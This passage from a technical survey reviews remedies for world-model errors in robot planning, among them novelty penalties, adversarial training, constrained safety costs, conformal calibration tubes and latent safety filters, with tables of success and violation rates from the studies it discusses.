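| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Every weight tested improved the results for the rope and the cloth, so the benefit there is probably real. The benefit for the grains is doubtful, because the smallest weight made the result worse. The paper's main comparison uses the best weight for each task, which exaggerates the gains and is another case of the optimizer's curse. Jing and Boularias suggest that too large a weight leaves the goal with too little influence on the plan.

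These results are better than the findings of Tian and colleagues would suggest. In their study, a plan's distance from the training images didn't show whether it would fail. Jing and Boularias applied their penalty to every predicted state during the search, and their models had far less data, so more of the errors may have looked unfamiliar.

A novelty penalty doesn't discourage a collision that the recordings show often. Recordings of random actions contain accidents, and in the maze with the randomly placed block, about one action in six was a hazard. An unfamiliar object that stays in view throughout also raises the penalty of every plan by a similar amount, so the penalty may hardly change which plan the planner chooses.

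Latent Energy Action Planning (LEAP), the method that Pham and Bera propose, stays near the recordings less directly. A network trained on demonstrations suggests a starting plan, and a gradient-based search refines it through LeWM. The score is

E = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² + 10 · (average squared error in the decoded state)

A second network decodes the last two predicted latent states into quantities such as positions, and the added term compares these with the known values at the goal. The planner also clips all actions to the permitted range. Over four tasks with 100 trials each, the method succeeded in an average of 94.8% of trials, compared with 77.5% for LeWM with CEM, and planning took 0.08 seconds longer per trial.

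Most of the improvement came from the demonstrated starting point and the different search, rather than the new term. In a separate set of 50 trials per task, CEM reached 77.0% success, LEAP with only the usual latent distance 91.0%, and full LEAP 96.5%, so those two changes together account for about 14 of the 19.5 points. Lowering the new term's weight from 10 to 3 or 1 reduced average success to below 91%, because the Reacher arm did much worse.

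Pham and Bera say that the score does not guarantee that a plan stays near the data. Both of its terms are computed from the same rollout, so if the model predicts that the robot passes through a wall and stops at the goal, the decoded position will also match the goal.

### Changing how the model is trained

The remedies so far work around a flawed model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests two ways to improve DINO-WM itself for a planner that follows gradients. The obvious one is to let the planner exploit the model, execute its plans in the simulator and train the model on what really happened. The other needs no simulator. It alters the recorded inputs slightly so as to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict well anyway:

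loss = max ‖ f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − E(o′) ‖²

The maximum is over small changes δ_z to the latent state and δ_a to the action, and o′ is the next recorded image. The training program approximates this maximum by shifting each number in the latent state and action a small distance in whichever direction would increase the error.

The next table gives success rates with replanning. The first three columns use the gradient planner.

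| Task | Original model | Trained on planner's own plans | Trained on perturbed recordings | Original model with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

When the model was trained on perturbed recordings, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of the time. Training on the planner's own plans helped only in PointMaze. Even there, it did not narrow the gap between the predicted and executed distance to the goal, whereas training on perturbed recordings did. The paper concludes that missing data was not the main problem. Many small bumps in a model's predictions create many false optima for a gradient planner, and training on perturbed recordings smooths them out.

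This conclusion applies to gradient planners and to models that already had plenty of recordings. PlaNet started from five random episodes and planned with CEM, and on several tasks it needed data from its own planning.

The perturbed loss still uses the recorded outcome as its target, so the model learns to react less sharply to small changes in an action without learning what the altered action would do. That could be a drawback near an obstacle, where a slightly longer movement can turn a near miss into a collision. The study reports success rates and distances to the goal, which don't show whether the method leads to such collisions.

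*Supervise What Decides Success* adds a different loss to LeWM, which makes the latent state record the quantities that define success:

L = L_LeWM + Σₖ (λₖ/dₖ) · ( ‖Wₖz − pₖ‖² + ‖Wₖẑ − pₖ‖² )

Here pₖ is a true quantity with dₖ dimensions, such as the position of the robot's hand, and λₖ is its weight. Wₖ is a linear formula that must recover pₖ from both the encoded state z and the predicted state ẑ. In a cube-stacking task, the hand had to end within 2 cm of its goal, but the typical error in reading the hand's position from LeWM's latent state was 3.2 cm. Training with this position as a target cut the error to 0.14 cm.

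Success rates rose much less. Over 2,000 trials per task, adding all the quantities in the success criterion raised success from 91.5% to 95.0% on Push-T, from 68.5% to 71.9% on the cube task and from 30.1% to 35.2% on stacking. It did not raise success on a task with a coffee machine. Each figure comes from one trained model. Adding the wrong quantity can lower success. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, adding only the object's position lowered success at stacking by 7.7 percentage points.

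Engineers could use the same loss to make a latent state encode the position of a person or an obstacle. If they looked only at success rates, they would see little reason to do so, because adding quantities outside the success criterion did not significantly change those rates.

### Removing unfamiliar objects from the image

In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) edit the world model's input instead of changing the model. They tested their method, ReOI, on a physical robot arm that had to move a toy pepper to a pan. A policy trained on demonstrations proposed plans, and the world model, DINO-WM, predicted their results. When the table held a box, kettle or pressure cooker that was absent from the training data, that object often warped or vanished in the predictions, and the pepper sometimes vanished too.

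ReOI uses this fault to find the unfamiliar objects.

1. The world model rolls out a familiar plan from the current image.
2. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that also reads images, lists the objects that have vanished or changed unnaturally by the fifth frame.
3. An image editor removes them and fills in the background.
4. The world model predicts the result of each proposed plan from the edited image.
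5. The system pastes the removed objects back into every predicted frame, using estimated depth to decide what is in front.
6. GPT-4o rejects plans that show a collision and picks the best of the others.

In ten trials per method, success rose from 20% with plain DINO-WM to 70% with ReOI, and collisions fell from 40% to 10%. A third method, which rejected any prediction too far from the training data, also had collisions in 10% of trials but never completed the task. The gain in success is fairly convincing, but the drop in collisions, from four trials to one, could easily be chance.

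The robot may be about to hit an object that has been removed from the images. If that object is a kettle, the gripper in the edited rollout moves as if the kettle weren't there, and the two overlap once the kettle is put back. Chen and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the robot must not touch such objects anyway, so the system should reject every plan with an overlap.

That makes safety depend entirely on the last step. In tests, GPT-4o correctly rejected 94% of unsafe or failing plans, and Llama 4 rejected 82%. If GPT-4o's mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of ten bad plans 46% of the time. It also receives only four frames of each plan, so it can miss a brief contact that happens between frames. An error in the estimated depth could place the kettle safely behind the gripper when it is really in the way. ReOI also assumes that the removed objects stay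 still. If the system removed a person's hand from the image and the hand then moved, every predicted frame would show it in its old place.

### Predicting a safety cost

None of these methods tells the world model what counts as harm. In *constrained* planning, each time step has a reward r and a separate safety cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is

maximise 𝔼[Σₜ rₜ] subject to 𝔼[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ b

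where b is the permitted total. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost predictor to DreamerV3 and trained it together with the rest of the world model, which gives the latent state a reason to include hazards.

One version plans with a modified CEM that predicts the cost of every sampled plan. If enough plans stay below the cost limit, it keeps the ones among them with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the plans with the lowest cost, so the search brings cost below the limit before it raises reward.

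Another version trains a policy in the model's rollouts and uses a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as a price on cost:

score = reward − λ · (cost − b)

Suppose a fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and a slow one a reward of 7 and no cost. The limit b affects both routes equally, so it can be ignored when comparing them. At λ = 0.5 the fast route wins by 8 to 7, and at λ = 1 the slow one wins by 7 to 6. The training program looks for the right price by repeating a simple step:

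λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average cost − b))

The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a rate set by α. SafeDreamer uses more elaborate versions of this update.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, a related method built on TD-MPC2. SPOWL considers a plan only if the model predicts at least as much reward and at most as much cost for it as for a cautious policy trained alongside the model. Otherwise the agent follows the policy. The next table gives reward and then cost per episode. The first column shows results for DreamerV3 on the two driving tasks and TD-MPC2 on the others.

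| Task | No safety cost | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing (images) | 775 / 580 | 763 / 0.04 | – |
| FormulaOne (images) | 32.2 / 56.4 | 25.3 / 0.4 | – |
| Point robot, reach goal | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Point robot, more hazards | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Car robot, reach goal | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |

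In car racing, SafeDreamer removed almost all the cost and lost only 2% of the reward. Cost in this task counts the steps in which a wheel skids, which a careful driver can avoid without going much slower. Reducing cost lowered reward far more in tasks where hazards lie between the robot and its goal. SPOWL's developers ran the tests in the lower four rows with position and distance readings instead of images, so those results may understate SafeDreamer's performance. In Huang and colleagues' own image-based tests, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward in the first of those tasks and kept the cost near zero.

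A limit on average cost is weaker than a safety constraint that must hold at every moment. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives, but its average cost was 2.2, where each unit is a time step with a collision or with the car off the road. A limit on violations per plan can also be loose. Latyshev and colleagues point out that a limit of one violation per three-step plan permits about 70 in a 200-step episode.

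### When the predicted cost is too low

A constraint on predicted cost can let the real cost exceed the limit if the model underestimates it. Suppose the limit is two collisions per episode and the model predicts only half of the collisions that occur. The penalty per collision stops rising when the predicted number falls to two, but the real number is then four.

Latyshev and colleagues showed how easily such an error arises. Their agent has five networks that estimate future cost, and they compared ways of combining the estimates during training. Taking the lowest, which is reckless for a cost, led to what they call "dangerous cost violations". Taking the highest made the agent too cautious, so they used the average. For rewards, where a low estimate is the cautious choice, the agent follows standard practice and uses the lower of two estimates.

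World models can also overestimate cost. Huang and colleagues set SafeDreamer's cost limit to 2 instead of 0 on image tasks because the model predicts a small cost even in completely safe states. With a limit of 0, the planner might reject every plan.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) proposes setting the penalty weight from the cost measured in real episodes. It proves that the gap between predicted and real cost is the sum of two errors, both averaged over the states that the real system visits. The first is the error in the predicted cost of each step, and the second is the error in future cost caused by mispredicting the next step. Training data can't provide useful bounds on these errors. With measured costs, the penalty weight in the example keeps rising until the real cost is two. SafeDreamer's planning version also sets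 the weight from measured cost, but its policy version uses predicted cost.

This remedy doesn't help if the encoder leaves out a person and the predicted cost of hitting them is therefore zero, because multiplying zero by any λ still gives zero. Measuring the cost also requires letting violations happen, and λ can be hard to set. Shmueli and Shperberg tested teams of agents in StarCraft battles, where losing a unit was the cost. Their method met five of the twelve limits that allowed some losses, and no method met a limit of zero. In an experiment with λ fixed at a very high value, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

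*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the Lagrangian step to a policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The policy trains inside a video generator, while a small network predicts the chance that the robot touches an obstacle at each step. The method adjusts the penalty weight using the average of the 16 highest predicted chances in a rollout, with a limit of 0.2. The next table gives results on simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target. SafeVLA also limits a measure of safety violations but trains without a world model.

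| Policy | Success | Success without collision | Successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52% | 39% | 25% |
| SafeVLA | 54% | 45% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 17% |

The last column is the share of successful runs that included a collision, calculated from the unrounded rates. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA thus comes from completing more tasks, not from making collisions less likely in completed tasks. In one task examined more closely, the predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit, but some successful runs still included a collision. *SafeDojo* notes that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the policy meets the limit on real cost.

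### What caution costs

The next table compares each remedy with the same or a similar system without it.

| Remedy | Effect on the task | Effect on safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on disagreement (Wall) | success 39% → 61% | not measured |
| Novelty detector (Jing and Boularias) | 7–42% closer to goal | not measured |
| LEAP (Pham and Bera) | success 77.5% → 94.8% | not measured |
| Training on perturbed recordings | success up 16–34 points | not measured |
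| Loss on success quantities (LeWM) | success −1 to +5 points | not measured |
| Removing unfamiliar objects (Chen and colleagues) | success 20% → 70% | collisions in 4 → 1 of 10 trials |
| SafeDreamer (driving) | reward down 2–21% | cost down over 99% |
| SPOWL | reward down 2–70% | cost down 95% or more |
| SafeDojo | success 52% → 65% | successes with a collision 25% → 17% |

The remedies that only correct for model error mostly improve task performance, because the errors were making the robot miss its goal. Their price is a weight that someone has to tune, and a poor choice can leave the planner worse off than before. Nobody can tell from these studies whether they also reduce harm. (UNISafe, described with the safety filters below, is a case where researchers use model uncertainty specifically to prevent unsafe actions.)

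Limiting a safety cost usually lowers reward, but some of the reward that SafeDreamer and SPOWL lose could be earned only by driving through hazards. SafeDojo is an exception because collisions in its tasks often knock over the target or block the arm, so avoiding obstacles also helps the robot finish. In all three, the developers defined violations in advance. SafeDojo's labels record only whether the robot touched an obstacle, so a light brush counts the same as a hard blow.

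## Statistical guarantees for plans made in latent space

A planner that keeps its predicted safety cost low can still cause harm if the predictions are wrong. *Conformal calibration* accounts for the model's errors without changing the model. An engineer measures the errors on cases not used to train it, then sets a threshold that keeps the rate of a chosen type of mistake below a chosen level. The method works with any model, good or bad, but it depends on a condition that a planner can easily break.

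### Setting a threshold from held-out hazards

Suppose a safety filter gives every proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. The scores come from a trained classifier, so some hazardous actions will score low. To choose the threshold, an engineer collects n hazardous actions that played no part in training and sorts their scores. For a target miss rate δ, Mootz and colleagues used this rule in their maze study:

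k = δ(n + 1), rounded down
threshold = the k-th lowest score

With 99 held-out hazards and a target of 2%, k = 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If the lowest scores are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.21, the filter rejects everything that scores 0.15 or more.

A new hazard brings the total to 100 scores. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The filter accepts it only if it scores below 0.15, which puts it in the lowest or second-lowest place, and the chance of that is 2 in 100. This holds however good the classifier is, but a bad classifier gives some hazards very low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions. With fewer than 49 hazards, k rounds down to 0 and the rule gives no threshold.

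The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but successive moments of one run usually aren't, and 99 frames of the same near-collision provide little more information than one. Mootz and colleagues therefore took a single hazard from each of 598 episodes and used the 11th-lowest score as the threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces each run to its highest score for the same reason, so only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

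The 2% is an average over both the held-out hazards and the new one, so the true miss rate depends on which 99 hazards were held out. By the binomial distribution, about 9% of sets of 99 lead to a true miss rate above 4%. The 2% is also an average over kinds of hazard, so the miss rate for one kind can be high, as it was for the block in the maze. Finally, the 2% rate applies to each hazard separately, so a planner that proposes many hazardous actions is likely to get at least one past the filter.

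### Pixels to Proofs: a tube of latent states

A filter of this kind judges one action at a time, but prediction errors build up over a whole plan. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLS², a method that calibrates the error of each predicted step and then requires every outcome those errors allow to satisfy the constraint.

Its world model resembles LeWM but is much smaller, with 5 or 12 numbers per image in the safety tests. The latent state also includes the change since the previous image, which gives information about speed. The predictor trains on rollouts of five steps. Training on single steps instead cut success on Reacher, the two-jointed arm, from 84% to 25% in a test without safety constraints.

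The next step is to measure the errors. Let e be the difference between the latent state that the model predicts and the encoding of the image that follows. Its score is

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where Σ is a covariance matrix describing which errors are typical. An error scores high if it is large in a direction where errors are normally small. Calibration gives a limit q, and all errors with r ≤ q form an ellipsoid. If a plan has T steps and the chance of any error falling outside its ellipsoid must stay below δ, each step gets a share of δ/T. For δ = 10% and ten steps, each ellipsoid has to contain 99% of the errors.

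The planner uses these ellipsoids to compute a *tube*, the set of latent states that the system may reach at each step. A tube can quickly become too wide to be useful, so the planner also chooses corrections that steer the system back towards the planned path. Suppose the latent state is a single number and each step adds an error of up to 0.1. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, the tube extends 0.1, 0.22 and 0.36 to each side after one, two and three steps. If corrections halve each deviation instead, it extends 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and never reaches 0.2. The accumulation bound still applies, but the corrections lower its sensitivity L. *System level synthesis*, a technique from control theory, optimises the plan and the corrections together, using a linear approximation of the model around the plan.

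The planner then has to keep the tube within the constraint. A classifier c gives each latent state a safety score, and Nath and colleagues calibrated its threshold η on images of violations. At every step k, the plan must satisfy

c(planned state) ≥ η + τₖ

where τₖ is the amount by which the score can drop inside the tube. The tube must also stay within a region that contains 90% of the calibration states.

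The simulation tests of SLS² used about 35 start-goal pairs per task. The version without a tube still has to satisfy the constraint, but only along the planned path.

| Task and constraint | Violations with tube | Violations without tube | Violations without constraint | Goal reached safely with tube | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: keep a joint out of a forbidden range | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.36 s |
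| Cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 6% | 69% | 100% | 94% | 0.36 s |
| Rope held by two arms: clear an obstacle | 0% | 31% | 46% | 89% | 0.65 s |

The tube made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks and added at most 9% to the computing time. Planning is still too slow for real-time control. The cube task runs at 20 control steps per second, and each search takes about seven times as long as one step, so the planner works only in a simulator that can be paused during the search. The violation rates are also uncertain, since a true rate of 8% would still produce no violations in 35 trials about one time in twenty. The researchers also ran the rope task on two physical arms, but with a planner that had neither the tube nor the constraint.

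The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It covers the chance that the latent state leaves the tube during one plan, but not the classifier's mistakes. The proof uses the linear approximation, and the tube has no separate allowance for how far that approximation differs from the network. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted error rate to 40%, so the guarantee is 60% at best. In the experiments, they also calibrated on expert runs already used to train the model, although the method calls for held-out recordings. Errors tend to be smaller on training data, which makes the tube too narrow.

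### JEPA-Shield: a tube in metres

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) checks the constraint in physical space. The task is to park a car, or a tractor with a trailer, using overhead images. The vehicle must not hit anything, leave the workspace or jackknife.

The system uses a trained LeWM and leaves it unchanged. A motion network, trained on measured positions, turns each rollout into positions and headings relative to where the vehicle is now. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current image. For calibration, the researchers gave each of 1,000 held-out trajectories a single score:

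R = max over all steps h and coordinates d of |predicted − true| / σ(h, d)

σ(h, d) is the largest error in the training data for that step and coordinate. With a 5% target, the limit q is the 951st-lowest score. If the next trajectory is exchangeable with the scored trajectories, there is at least a 95% chance that it stays within q·σ(h, d) of the prediction in every coordinate at every step. SLS² has to divide the 5% among the steps, but that isn't necessary here because R is the largest error, relative to σ, over a whole trajectory.

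The shield then tests how much of a plan the vehicle can safely carry out. It checks whether the vehicle could make the first planned move and brake to a stop with the whole tube clear of unsafe areas. If so, it checks the first two moves followed by braking, and so on. At the first failure it keeps the last version that passed, so the vehicle always has a plan that ends in a stop. The planner applies the shield to every candidate, then to the final plan, which is a weighted average of the candidates. The final plan needs its own check because the average of a path to the left of a pillar and one to the right may hit the pillar.

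The next table covers 96 trials per task. The third task takes place in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park.

| Version | Success, car | Success, tractor-trailer | Success, photorealistic car | Unsafe runs, tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with a penalty on predicted contact | 29% | 35% | 57% | 42% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75% | 60% | 84% | 34% |
| Shield without the tube | 78% | 73% | 98% | some |
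| Full JEPA-Shield | 84% | 82% | 99% | 0% |

The full system had no violations in its 288 trials, so the true rate in scenarios like these is probably below about 1%. It also parked successfully more often than the other versions, since a run that ends in a collision or a jackknife cannot succeed.

The version in the first row uses a network to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the planner adds a large penalty if that distance is negative. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues write of this approach that "a finite penalty does not constitute a constraint certificate". If the penalty is 100, a plan that goes through an obstacle and has a cost of 5 before the penalty totals 105, so the planner prefers it to any obstacle-free plan with a cost above 105.

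JEPA-Shield's guarantee also has limits. It applies to a plan that the vehicle executes without replanning, but in the tests the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. It covers only the end of each 0.2-second block, and at top speed the vehicle travels 30 centimetres between these points. It also assumes that the second network never misses an unsafe area and that the obstacles stand still.

### When a latent guarantee holds for the world

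The tube in *Pixels to Proofs* consists of latent states, so a further argument has to connect it to physical events. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, supply part of it. They use a *barrier function* φ, which assigns each latent state a safety value, with zero as the limit. In the latent model, the controller makes sure that

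dφ/dt ≥ −αφ

so φ can fall only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it gets there. The real system moves differently from the model. If the latent velocity is wrong by at most γ, and φ changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, the real system satisfies only

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

The right-hand side reaches zero at φ = −Lγ/α, and φ can't fall below that value. A margin of Lγ/α therefore covers the model's error. With L = 0.5, γ = 1 and α = 4, the margin is 0.125. As in the earlier bounds, γ is a worst-case error that nobody can measure.

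This margin doesn't help when a safe and an unsafe state share a latent state. Lutkus and colleagues deal with that by counting a latent state as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it, which may leave nothing to certify. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues add a margin for it, the fiber defect D described earlier. If φ never exceeds the true safety margin h at the reference states, then

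h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

where D is now the largest defect over all latent states. To keep h above zero, the controller has to enforce a stricter barrier, lowered by both amounts.

One of their examples shows that the two margins are independent. The latent state stays constant, and φ is always 0.5. The true margin is 0.5 − 0.5v, where v is a quantity the encoder drops. This quantity starts no higher than 0.8 and follows dv/dt = 0.5 − a·v, so a controls how fast it settles. At a = 0.8, the true margin never falls below 0.1. It can fall to 0 at a = 0.5 and to −0.5 at a = 0.25, and it falls without limit at a = 0 or below. The latent model is exact in every case, so Lγ/α is always zero.

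For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that D is finite exactly when safety doesn't depend on any hidden motion that persists. They also estimated both margins for the pairs of cart-and-pole encoders described earlier. With α = 4, the margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to keep the cart's position, and for none of the 29 others that they could assess. Yet the cart stayed on its track with 59 of the 60 encoders, so a controller can be safe without a certificate. The estimates come from sampled states, so they are not certificates.

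Calibrating against physical outcomes avoids part of this problem. JEPA-Shield compares its predictions with measured positions, so any information LeWM has lost about the vehicle's motion increases the measured error and widens the tube. In SLS², if the latent state doesn't capture a violation, some images of violations get high safety scores, and the threshold rises until the planner can hardly move. Missing information then limits the planner's progress rather than making its plans less safe, as long as the held-out cases include the relevant hazard.

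### Recorded actions and planned actions

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that the held-out cases used for calibration contain recorded actions, but the planner chooses its own. SLS² and JEPA-Shield calibrate on runs by experts or existing controllers, and the maze filters were calibrated on random actions. Because a planner tends to exploit the model's errors, exchangeability between the calibration cases and the planned ones can fail where those errors are most harmful.

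Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that their 95% guarantee doesn't hold for all candidates at once. For the tractor-trailer, each round of the search has 640 candidate plans. If 5% of these, or 32 plans, would leave their tubes, the planner may select those 32 because they seem to offer a shortcut. Nath and colleagues argue that the transitions in their expert runs resemble those met during planning, and they keep the tube inside the familiar region. But that region restricts latent states, not actions, and in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, exploited plans led to predicted states that looked entirely familiar.

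Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much a change in actions can affect error limits that were each meant to contain 90% of the errors. They used a released DINO-WM and 192 one-step transitions from a physical robot arm. They drew the calibration cases mostly from small movements and the test cases mostly from large ones, without changing the model or the physics.

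| Shift towards large movements | Errors within the limit | After reweighting | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 500 |
| Weak | 82% | 91% | 366 |
| Medium | 69% | 92% | 175 |
| Strong | 55% | 91% | 73 |

Under the strong distribution shift, 45% of the errors exceeded a limit that only 10% were meant to exceed. Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling recorded transitions, so the experiment shows that calibration can fail this badly but doesn't measure how badly it fails with a real planner.

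*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a controller whose own replanning decisions made its uncertainty limit less reliable. The controller runs a robot policy without a world model and replans more often when its uncertainty is high. The limit was meant to be exceeded 10% of the time, but it was exceeded 16% of the time in ordinary runs and 33% of the time when the controller chose when to replan. The increase appeared in every task, so a different mix of tasks cannot explain it.

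A planner that searches for high scores could do worse than either of these, though nobody has measured it in the same way. The objection weakens the proofs more than the test results, because JEPA-Shield's own planner chose the plans used in its 288 violation-free trials.

### Ways to restore the guarantee

Mittal and Gupta's remedy, shown in the reweighted column of the table, is to weight each calibration case by how much more often it occurs in use than in the recordings. They estimate the weights with a classifier that learns to distinguish the two sources, which requires the planner's proposals but not their outcomes. These weights, like the coverage weights in the theory section, can't make up for an action missing from the recordings. Large weights also reduce the effective number of cases. Capping the weights at 5 raised that number from 73 to 125, but the share of errors within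 the limit fell to 84%. The test was easy because the classifier received movement size, the feature that defined the shift. Plans that exploit the model's errors may differ from the recordings in subtler ways, as those on the cube task did. The method also covers only one step at a time.

Another remedy is to calibrate on the planner's own actions, which Mootz and colleagues name as future work for their maze filters. This is circular, because a new threshold changes the planner's actions and so makes the calibration data out of date. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, avoid this problem by changing the plan gradually. Their example is a car that must keep clear of a pedestrian who reacts to it.

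1. Start with a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is certainly large enough, such as 2 metres.
2. Drive the resulting plan many times and calibrate a new radius on what the pedestrian did.
3. Calculate how far the next change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path, and add that distance to the radius.
4. Plan again with the new radius and repeat.

If the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres and the change of plan can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, the next radius is 1.5 metres. The guarantee then holds in every round at the chosen confidence level. It requires a safe starting point and a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. That limit can become very large over long plans, for the same reason the accumulation bound does. The tests used a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter, but no world model that learns from images.

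Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold during use, tightening it after a mistake and relaxing it otherwise. They don't need exchangeability, but they limit only the long-run average error rate. A 2% rate over 10,000 decisions allows 200 mistakes, and all of them could happen in one afternoon. The system also has to detect each mistake before it can adjust the threshold, so it can respond to a collision only after the harm has occurred.

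The remaining option is to restrict the planner. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that estimating the risk of many policies and picking the least restricted one that looks safe isn't enough, because this favours policies whose risk is underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse again. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how many times more likely the new policy can be to take any given action. If the limit is a factor of three, the new policy's violation rate can be at most three times the safe policy's. Calibration on the safe policy's data then often justifies a looser limit, depending on which actions caused violations. Actions that the safe policy never takes stay forbidden, so a planner couldn't exploit the model's errors about them.

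Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical question answering, on choosing which data to label and on designing biological molecules, but not on robots. The guarantee again concerns an average, and it assumes that the environment doesn't change. It also requires knowing how likely each policy is to take a given action. A cross-entropy search returns a plan without this probability, so an engineer would first have to turn the planner into a policy with known probabilities.

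## Safety filters tested on physical robots

The researchers in the previous section tested their guarantees against safety constraints only in simulators. Most of the evidence from physical robots concerns a simpler method, the *latent safety filter*, which works on the latent state of a world model and can filter actions proposed by a person, a policy or a planner. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. This constraint would be very hard to write as a formula, but anyone can label the images that show sweets on the table.

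### How the filter decides

A classifier trained on such labels gives each latent state a *margin* ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The margin alone warns too late. If the arm has just jerked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, although none has fallen out yet. The filter therefore learns a *safety value* V, which is the lowest margin the robot will meet from now on if it does its best to avoid failure:

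V(z) = min( ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) ), where z′ = f(z, a)

The formula comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory that normally requires known equations of motion. Here the world model's predictor f replaces those equations.

Suppose the robot from the doorway example is driving fast towards a person. It hasn't touched anyone, so its margin is 0.8. Braking would lead to a state with a value of −0.2, and driving on would lead to one with a value of −0.6. V is therefore min(0.8, −0.2) = −0.2, which means the robot can no longer avoid a collision. One step earlier, the margin was 0.9. Braking would have led to a state with a value of 0.3, while driving on led to the current state, with a value of −0.2. V was therefore min(0.9, 0.3) = 0.3, so the robot could still have avoided the collision, but only by braking.

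The filter allows the proposed action if V(z′) is above a small threshold, such as 0.1, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. In the example, the filter would have braked at the earlier step.

Nobody can compute V exactly for a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The same training produced the backup policy. This training requires no accidents beyond those already in the recordings. But the backup policy is optimised against the model's predictions, so it can learn to exploit the model's errors, just as a planner can.

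### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

For a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, the researchers could compute the true safety value on a grid. The filter, which received images and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a version that received the true state. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the filter's backup policy avoided a collision 240 times, compared with 246 for the true-state version.

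In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, though it could touch and tilt them. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced how often the arm knocked over a red block from 36% to 20%, and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. A rival filter that limits the predicted risk of a violation reduced violations to 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that 70% of runs ended with the task unfinished.

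The robot was a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm that many laboratories use. The researchers trained DINO-WM on 1,300 recordings from two cameras: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm picking up the bag without a spill, and 150 of it spilling sweets. They then tested the filter on two imitation policies, one that had learned from good demonstrations and one that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed.

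Without the filter, the badly taught policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 grasps, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled them in four of 15, losing a single Skittle in three of those grasps and 24% of the bag in the fourth. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The well-taught policy spilled one Skittle in 15 grasps both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it worse.

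Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a known unsafe movement with bags that were not in the model's training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised these as bags, but the predictor had not learned how they move. The filter therefore handled changes in appearance better than changes in physics, the reverse of what the colour tests on Push-T might suggest. DINOv2's large and varied training set may explain why new colours did not cause failures.

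### UNISafe: treating uncertainty as a failure

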